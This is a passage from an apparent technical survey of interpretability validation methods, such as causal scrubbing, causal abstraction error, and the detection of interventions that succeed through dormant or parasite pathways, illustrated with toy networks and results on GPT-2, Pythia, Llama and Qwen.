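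Circuit researchers use some of these terms differently. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a circuit complete if removing it ruins the network's performance, which is closer to necessity as the term is used here.

### A variable stored twice

Consider a network whose input is 0 or 1. It copies the input into two neurons and outputs the larger of the two values. The high-level model has one variable, V, which equals the input and determines the output. There are only four pairs:

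| Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Output after swapping one copy | Output after swapping both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping one copy scores 3/4 overall and 1/2 on the pairs where the output should change. This swap can turn the output on but not off, because the other copy still holds a 1. Swapping both copies scores 4/4.

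In the necessity experiment, the base is 0 and the source is 1. The experimenter holds the first copy at 0 and changes the second to 1, and the output becomes 1. The first copy is therefore sufficient but not necessary for turning the output on, and necessary but not sufficient for turning it off.

This experiment needs no new runs, because holding the first copy at 0 while the second becomes 1 creates the same state as an ordinary swap of the first copy with 1 as the base and 0 as the source. A score averaged over all ordered pairs therefore already includes both experiments, but it does not show which one failed.

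*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends treating the two directions of patching separately. Given a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that doesn't, moving a clean state into the corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency, and moving a corrupted state into the clean run (noising) tests necessity. If the network above output the smaller of its two copies, swapping one copy would turn the output off but not on. The score would still be 3/4, so only the separate results for each direction would distinguish this network from the original.

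Testing both directions doesn't always reveal redundancy. Suppose a network stores the bit in three copies and outputs the majority value. Swapping one copy never changes the output, so it scores 2/4, the same as doing nothing. Swapping any two copies scores 4/4. Any two copies also pass the necessity and completeness experiments, because they always outvote the remaining one. Three different alignments therefore pass every test, and each omits a copy that is as important as the two it includes.

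A late location can be sufficient just because it combines the results of earlier steps. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Moving the neuron's value into a run on random words (denoising) restores "Prize". Moving the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word in the original run (noising) destroys the completion. Denoising therefore identifies only the neuron, even though the head and both words are also necessary.

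*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence as a combination of four results: patching a component restores the behaviour, ablating it (removing its normal contribution) destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement circuit preserves the behaviour, and the effects carry over to new examples.

### Backup components and Mueller's argument

Language models contain backups too. In the repeated-name task, some of GPT-2's attention heads copy the correct name to the output. If researchers disable one of them, other heads that were not doing this job take over. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this compensation is only partial. One study of this "Hydra effect" found that it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a head that adds 10 to the correct answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 3. The experiment would still show that the head contributes,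 but would understate how much.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that redundancy is a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which look for causes by changing one thing and checking whether the effect changes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing just one changes nothing, and the test finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway, they call it preemption. Backup heads are an example of preemption.

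Researchers can look for backups by disabling a component they have found and seeing which others start to matter. When the behavior is overdetermined, they may have no component to start from, so they have to test sets of components. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many to search through, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then systematically miss those kinds. Effects in neural networks come in degrees, so each redundant part should have at least a small effect, but Mueller points out that researchers usually discard effects below some threshold.

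But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components' contributions usually add up. The redundant neurons in Yavuz's experiment behaved this way.

The argument seems strongest against searches that remove one component at a time. A swap test in both directions catches the two-copy network, and Mueller similarly recommends disabling a component where it is active and activating it where it isn't. DAS is also less vulnerable, because it can move several copies within one hidden state together, but it can still miss copies at other tokens. In the belief experiments with Llama, for example, at some layers changing the answer took two swaps at different places in the prompt.

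Chen and colleagues turn the two directions into a way of classifying connections. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and adders, and search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | part of an AND gate |
| no | yes | part of an OR gate |
| yes | yes | part of an adder |

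In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates linked paths for different functions that the task needs. The two searches must use comparable thresholds, since otherwise an adder can be misclassified as an OR or AND gate. They also point out that a search for the smallest circuit that performs a task will keep only one input to each OR gate, because the gate works with any one of them.

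A part can also matter to an explanation without affecting the output by itself. Mueller re-examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which an earlier study had found in a small Pythia model. The circuit contained a feature for "next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then searched for parts that affect this feature, instead of parts that affect the final answer, and found a chain of detectors, first for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original circuit was correct as an account of the output, but it left out how the model recognises a sequence.

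### Isolation

A part can pass the sufficiency experiment because it contains too much information. Swapping a whole hidden state may transfer a city's country from the source input to the base input, but it can also transfer the continent, language and time zone. *RAVEL* separates these effects with a two-part score. Cause measures whether the answer changes under swaps that should change it, and Iso, for isolation, measures whether it stays the same under swaps that should preserve it.

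In Llama 2, on prompts with new wording, swapping the whole state scored 39.5% overall and sparse-autoencoder features scored 46.8%, compared with 66% for multi-task DAS. Using more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so an alignment can do well on one of the two scores just by having very many or very few dimensions. The directions for a city's country already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but their Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. The model seems to represent the attributes together at first and separate them gradually in later layers.

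Every supervised method in the study had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Because different methods failed on the same pairs, the model itself probably entangles those attributes.

A low Iso score also doesn't always mean that the alignment is bad. A model that computes the continent from the country should answer "Asia" after an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, but *RAVEL* counts "Europe" as correct. The benchmark in effect tests a high-level model in which the attributes are independent. A researcher who thinks that the continent depends on the country should add that dependence to the high-level model and change the counterfactual labels to match.

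### Causal scrubbing

The completeness experiment is the central idea of causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022. Causal scrubbing keeps every high-level variable fixed, replaces as much of the network's activity as the hypothesis allows, and checks whether performance stays the same, rather than testing for a predicted change.

Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test works as follows:

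1. Replace A's activation with one from an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace B's activation in the same way, using an input whose second number is above 3.
3. Replace C's activation with one from any random input.
4. Repeat the procedure inside A and B. A should depend only on the first number, for example, so the other two numbers that feed into it can come from a random input.

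All the replacements happen in the same run. The final score compares average performance with and without them.

Redwood applied this to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis specified what each of three attention heads checks. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. Two versions of the hypothesis that also specified how some of those heads get their information scored 88% and 84%. A version that specified this for all three heads scored 72%, and testing it required combining activations from up to 51 inputs.

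The other test was on induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence (predicting "B" after "A B … A"). The textbook account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Redwood raised the figure to 86% by allowing information to flow along more paths, for example by letting the relevant head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The low first score is useful because it shows that the textbook account, while correct about a mechanism in the model, leaves out much of what makes that mechanism work.

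A high score is less informative. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. It can also miss components that suppress a rule of thumb. On inputs where the rule works, these components make performance worse, so scrubbing them improves it and can hide other gaps in the hypothesis. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the detail would change the score most.

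Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative, because it helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks few people adopted it partly because it correctly makes explanations look bad. A commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing. Both can be right, since those models are far simpler than a language model.

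### Where the methods disagree

Erik Jenner and his co-authors compared three methods on the Alignment Forum: causal scrubbing, the swap test, and locally consistent abstractions, which Jenner had proposed. The local method looks for a translation from the network's activations to the high-level variables, then checks each step of the computation separately. Translating a step's inputs and then applying the high-level rule must give the same result as running the network's step and then translating its output. The swap test and causal scrubbing check only the final output.

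They conclude that an exact causal abstraction passes both the swap test and the local check. Apart from that, probably no method is stricter than another, and each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Three small examples show how this happens, assuming the local check takes its activations from one input at a time.

| Network and hypothesis | Swap test | Causal scrubbing | Local check |
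| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The output is the larger of two copies; the hypothesis mentions only one copy | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Two neurons hold one input bit each and the output is 1 if both are 1; the hypothesis is that each neuron holds both bits | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The output is always 0; the hypothesis is that a neuron holding the first input bit holds the second | accepts | accepts | rejects |

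In the two-copy network, the copies always agree on ordinary inputs, so the output equals the copy in the hypothesis and the local check passes. Scrubbing gives a random value to the copy the hypothesis leaves out. When the input is 0 and the random value is 1, the output is wrong, so accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

In the network with two input bits, scrubbing may replace a neuron's value only with its value on an input that has the same two bits. The replacement is therefore always identical to the original, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The same happens with any hypothesis in which every part of a network carries the whole input. A swap shows that the hypothesis is wrong. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the first neuron's value from the source should, under the hypothesis, bring in a 0 and change the output to 0. But the neuron holds only the first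 bit, which is 1 in both inputs, so the output stays at 1.

In the network that always outputs 0, nothing inside can affect the output, so methods that test only the output accept any account of the internal computation. The local check rejects this account because no translation can recover the second bit from a neuron that holds the first.

These disagreements partly reflect different aims. The local check may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a mechanism exists, even if there is a second copy, but removing a behaviour requires knowing about every copy.

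### Causal abstraction error

The usual definitions of abstraction allow a researcher to leave parts of a network out of the alignment, and IIA never tests those parts directly. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a score that does, the causal abstraction error (CAE). One version works as follows:

1. Choose some high-level variables at random and a random value for each.
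2. For each of them, choose a low-level state that the alignment translates into that value, and set the low-level system to it.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the parts that the alignment leaves out, using noise for continuous values and random values for bits.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result, and measure how far apart the two results are.

CAE is the average distance, so 0 means perfect agreement. It is a form of the graded abstraction defined earlier, but it uses a distance instead of a similarity and an extended set of interventions. Unlike IIA, it requires an explicit translation for every value and can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs.

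One of their test systems shows why the overwriting step matters. The hypothesis is that x sets m and m sets y. The real system computes y as "m, or exactly one of a and b", but in ordinary runs a and b are always equal, so y always equals m. Swapping m gives a perfect score. Holding m fixed and swapping in a and b together from another input changes nothing, so m passes the necessity experiment too. But overwriting a and b with independent random values makes them differ half the time, and y is then wrong whenever m is 0.

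Méloux and colleagues validated the score on ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations. The systems included gas particles described by the gas laws, animals described by predator–prey equations, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, simulated down to its transistors. They also deliberately broke each system's explanation. Of the more than thirty scores they compared, including prediction error, probing accuracy and similarity of representations, those based on causal abstraction best separated valid explanations from broken ones.

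They then built six small systems with subtler faults. Both versions of CAE detected all six. Without the overwriting step, the same scores missed the two that involve left-out parts. The table compares Méloux and colleagues' reported results for IIA with what the definition of a swap implies.

| Fault in the explanation | Should swaps reveal it? | Did IIA detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omits a resource that can change the prey population | no | no |
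| Omits the backup path through a and b | no | no |
| Has m = 3x where the system has m = 2x, with a later rule that compensates | no | no |
| Has y depend on m, when the system computes y directly from x | yes | yes |
| Is wrong only for a value of m that never occurs | no | yes |
| Has y depend directly on x, when the system computes y from m | yes | no |

The last two results are the reverse of what they should be. In the final system, m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the faulty explanation has y = 3x + 2. Setting m in a base run (x = 1) to its value from a source run (x = 2) changes the system's y from 5 to 8, but the explanation still predicts 5. Any swap between runs with different x exposes this fault, so the study's version of IIA probably differs from the usual one, and its ranking of the two scores calls for some caution.

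The fault with m = 3x is also debatable. The two models differ only in the scale they use for m, and a swap does not distinguish them because it copies whatever value the network has. CAE rejects the explanation because it requires an exact translation between the values. That is an advantage if the researcher cares how the network encodes the variable, rather than only how the network uses it.

The ten systems provide less evidence for the overwriting step than their number suggests, because in most of them the alignment leaves nothing out and there was nothing to overwrite. One appendix lists only the gene network and the logic circuit as exceptions, but another describes the logic circuit as having no omitted parts. The two small systems with omitted parts provide most of the support.

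When CAE is applied to a neural network, random noise can create states that the network never produces, so a high error may reflect a mechanism that never operates in practice. Using values from real inputs, as causal scrubbing does, avoids some of this problem but would miss the backup path above if a and b were 0 on every input.

The researcher also has to decide which parts of the network should be inert. In the small ReLU network for comparing pairs, the second hidden layer belongs to no variable, but it carries the results of the comparisons to the output. Overwriting it would ruin the output even though the alignment is exact. Méloux and colleagues label such parts "internal" and exempt them from the test. This is reasonable, but a researcher could also protect a weak hypothesis by exempting parts whose tests would refute it. The researcher should therefore fix the list of exempt parts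 before the test and report it with the score.

Estimating CAE takes few interventions when a fault shows up often, and about 30 were enough for most of the systems. To see how this number grows as faults become rarer, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. For a list of n numbers, this happens on average once in n trials, and they needed about 2.5n interventions to detect the fault 95% of the time. The number of interventions depended on how rare the fault was, not on the size of the transformer. Finding a fault that appears on one input in a million would take millions of random trials.

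## Detecting swaps that succeed by the wrong route

A swap along learned directions often creates a hidden state that no input produces. The later layers may turn this state into the predicted answer through a path that doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. IIA counts this as a success, although it isn't evidence of how the network normally works.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons. On an ordinary run, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it had another value.

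Suppose a search proposes the direction (1, 1, 0), halfway between the first two neurons. A swap along this direction subtracts the base's value of h₁ + h₂ from the source's and adds half the result to each of those neurons. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the swap adds 2 to each.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
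| Swap h₁ alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap h₂ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap h₃ alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap gives the source's value for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100%, even though neither of its neurons normally carries x to the output. The disconnected neuron determines how far the swap moves the state, and the dormant neuron passes that movement on to the output.

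Language models can have many such directions. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a block called an MLP, which expands a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons and then projects the result back down to 768. The projection discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the activations along some of those will vary with whatever a researcher is looking for.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the repeated-name task in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find one direction for the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the full hidden state after that layer. They then split each direction into a part that affects the relevant later components and a part that does not affect them, and swapped along only the part that does.

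| What the swap replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects later components | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that affects later components | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the repeated name on average. Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and replacing the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the original answer. The hidden-state direction passes both checks. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

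Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could change the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated the effect. They also studied ROME, a popular editing method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. They showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention almost never worked without the ignored part. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME can rewrite a fact at layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

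### Is it an error to use such a direction?

Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how the network represents things.

In their main argument, Wu and colleagues apply the splitting test to the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using only the second part in the example above raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5, so the test seems to reject the one neuron it should accept.

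This result depends on the length of the vector. (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues leave it at that length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the line the vector spans, which requires stretching it to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third neuron passes. But (1, 1, 0) also passes, because the network's output depends on the hidden state along only one line, and both directions have a component along it. Without stretching, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine third neuron does. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

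A genuine encoding varies with the input, and some of that variation can still lie in dimensions that the next layer ignores. A large ignored part is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network can be described in rotated coordinates, where it computes x − x + x and the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the first of the three copies. On this view, the swap changes a real copy of the input whose effect another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a language model would contain a pair of copies that cancel.

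The two sides also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the answers right, as a failure to find anything. They add that a change in the logit difference can be misleading, because lowering the preferred name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is much larger than in that example. It corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring them down to about 6.5 to 1. That is a large effect for one component when several normally contribute to the task.

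Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces the source's answer would pass this test even if it did not work for any other fact.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since both locate the variable in the same place. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the repeated-name task, they got an IIA of about 70% in the hidden state after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The MLP direction is a valid way to influence the output but poor evidence of where GPT-2 normally stores the name's position, so whether it is an error depends on the claim.

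### Off-distribution states

Dormant pathways matter only if swaps push the network into unusual states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues show that they often do. Suppose the ordinary hidden states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Swaps can produce states outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Rotating the coordinates prevents this only if the states form such a box in the new coordinates.

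Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move a network's states from ordinary ones: Boundless DAS, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and adding the average difference between two classes of states. With all three, the altered states were further from the ordinary ones than two samples of ordinary states were from each other.

Many of these deviations are harmless. If the later layers don't use a dimension, an unusual value there doesn't affect what they compute. The same is true if they use only the sign of a coordinate and the swap changes only its size. But whether a deviation is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A deviation that cancels out by the end of the network can still undermine a claim about the layer where it cancels.

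Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, in which four numbers (a, b, c, d) feed three neurons:

- ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- ReLU(b − 0.5)
- ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns a state to class A if any neuron is active, and to class B otherwise. The only ordinary states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B, and none of them activates the third neuron. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network assigns the new state to class A, as intended, but only because the third neuron now has a value of 0.5. An ordinary swap can also activate this neuron. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which sets the third neuron to 1.

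An unusual state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value pushes the answer towards a third class, C. The altered state still gives A when this value is 0.5, but it gives C when the value is 0.9, although no ordinary state would. A researcher who tested only at 0.5 would miss this.

The paper's remedy adds a term to the DAS loss that penalises the distance between each swapped state and the average of ordinary hidden states that already have the intended combination of variable values. In the Alpaca price-range experiment, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training the alignment on a version of this penalty alone reduced the gap between swapped and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007 on the paper's distance measure, while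 IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes not seen in training.

The penalty treats all deviations alike, so it may remove harmless ones and leave a harmful one in place. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for distinguishing harmful deviations from harmless ones.

### Parasite features

A swap can also succeed by the wrong route without a dormant direction. Suppose a language model's hidden state has two coordinates:

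- g is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one. The model ignores it when choosing a verb.
- n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model chooses a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive.

A swap along the diagonal (1, 1) adds half of the combined difference in g and n to each coordinate. If b marks the base and s the source, the new value of n is

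n_new = ½(n_b + n_s) + ½(g_s − g_b)

The first term is −1, 0 or 1. If the base is masculine and the source feminine, the second term is 2, which always outweighs the first.

| Masculine base | Feminine source | n_new | Verb after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| singular | singular | 1 | plural |
| singular | plural | 2 | plural |
| plural | singular | 2 | plural |
| plural | plural | 3 | plural |

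With a feminine base and a masculine source, n_new lies between −3 and −1, so the verb is always singular. The verb's number follows the source's gender on every pair that differs in gender, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb. A researcher who tested only such pairs would report an IIA of 100% for the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Testing pairs with the same gender would show the error, because swapping between two feminine singular subjects leaves the verb singular, where the hypothesis predicts a plural.

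*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such cases. A discriminative direction, like g, separates hidden states by some property of the input. A steering direction, like n, changes the output predictably when an intervention moves the hidden state along it. A parasite feature is an alignment that joins a direction of each kind even though the model processes them independently.

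They prove that rotations can produce parasite features if the discriminative direction separates the inputs widely enough. In the example, g has to be larger than n. If g were only ±0.5, the second term would be ±0.5 and could not outweigh two singular subjects. Invertible linear maps are less limited, because they can stretch the state as well as rotate it. A swap of one coordinate under such a map has the form

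h_new = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

where r is the direction that the swap reads from and w the direction that it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, while a linear map requires only that r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10), the swap reads gender and adds ten times the difference to n. Even if g is only ±0.5, this changes n by 10. Highly flexible non-linear maps were already known to produce false matches, but these maps use only straight directions.

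#### Gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues trained alignments in real models for the absurd hypothesis that "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". All the subjects were singular, so a model that has learned English grammar should never predict "are". They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map that rotates the whole state and then stretches two coordinates.

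The flexible map had strong effects across many layers of Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. Restricting a search to rotations, as DAS does, therefore doesn't fully protect against swaps that succeed by the wrong route.

In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, the flexible map linked the topic of a review to its sentiment. Swapping in the topic from a sentence about food made the model favour "negative", and swapping in the topic from one about entertainment made it favour "positive", even when the adjectives in both sentences agreed. On new sentences, the swap multiplied the odds of the favoured label by 37 on average.

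#### The carry in addition

The carry in two-digit addition is a plausible variable, unlike those hypotheses, which nobody would propose seriously. In the MIB benchmark, DAS had reached only 65% for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues used the flexible map and found an alignment that controlled it far better.

Three checks suggest that this alignment is a parasite:

- Using the same method, they trained maps in which the carry changes the answer by some other number n. Every n from 1 to 9 scored at least 96.6%. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 could change the answer from 91 to 84 as easily as to 81, so a high score for 10 is no evidence that the model uses a carry.
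- They moved states around the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answer changed at each point. The inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For real number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
- They removed the two coordinates from ordinary runs. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions.

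The last result is suggestive but not decisive, because the drop, though small, is more than twice the reported spread among random removals, and backup components could hide a larger contribution. Substituting other numbers is the most persuasive check because it directly tests whether the method can fail. None of the three checks shows that Llama has no carry variable.

#### How this differs from a dormant pathway

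Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's cases as a special kind of parasite feature. In the dormant-pathway construction, no later computation uses one direction, and the other never varies on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature can exist without either condition. For example, the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number varies constantly in ordinary text. In the worked example, swapping a feminine singular source into a masculine singular base gives n = 1, exactly its normal value for a plural subject. Every later step that depends on n then behaves normally, and the only abnormal part is that gender changed n, which doesn't happen in the model without the swap.

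The definition requires the two directions to be independent in the model's computation, but it gives no exact test for independence. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are closely related, so the argument for calling that alignment a parasite depends on the experiments.

### Planting false pathways on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which swaps succeed by the wrong route, so it is hard to measure how well a detector works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, between "he" and "she" after phrases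 like "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit computes ReLU(u · x − b), where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of their prompts, so the unit outputs 0 on ordinary runs and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes x further along u can activate the unit. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, they switched the units off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

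There are four kinds of planted pathway. Three are visible in individual neurons: new units that are normally silent, extra input to one existing neuron, and extra input spread over 64 neurons. The fourth spreads its input over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

#### Scoring a detector

A detector assigns each successful intervention a suspicion score. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random false success higher than a random genuine one. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the detector tends to score genuine successes higher than false ones.

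One way to detect these swaps is to measure how far the altered state is from ordinary states. Two versions of this detector, using the nearest ordinary state and the local shape of the ordinary states, had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the gender task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. False successes were often closer to ordinary states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small change to the state can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. They chose the strength of the planted pathways, so it is unclear how strongly this applies to natural ones. But the results show that a state can look ordinary and still lead to the answer by the wrong route.

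#### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its logit difference.
3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts.

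If the intervention produces a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical difference is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

For the three visible kinds of pathway, this test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen regard these results mainly as a sanity check. The normal range of a silent planted unit is exactly 0, so clamping switches it off, which is almost how they defined a false success.

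Pathways within the normal ranges are harder to detect, and the AUROC for them fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards similar ordinary states before clamping raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, the AUROC with this change was still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

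Clamping would also miss the parasite feature in the worked example when it sets n to 1, because 1 is n's normal value for a plural verb.

#### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which a visible pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Model | Gender task | Verb agreement |
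| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS optimises only for the predicted output, so nothing in its objective favours the model's own mechanism over a planted one that is easier to use. GPT-2's low figures for verb agreement fit this explanation, because the natural signal for that task is strong.

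Another test used a restricted version of DAS, barred from the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions along which the hidden state varies most. If the real variable lies in this excluded subspace, any success must come from somewhere else. On the gender task in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded in 12–26% of cases, and visible pathways dominated every one of these successes.

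In GPT-2, nearly all of ordinary DAS's successful swaps relied on visible pathways. Adding a penalty on unusual activity in the later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate on the gender task fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

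#### Models without planted pathways

The planted pathways show that a swap can succeed by the wrong route. To measure how often this happens in unmodified models, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to them and counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. For standard interventions, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

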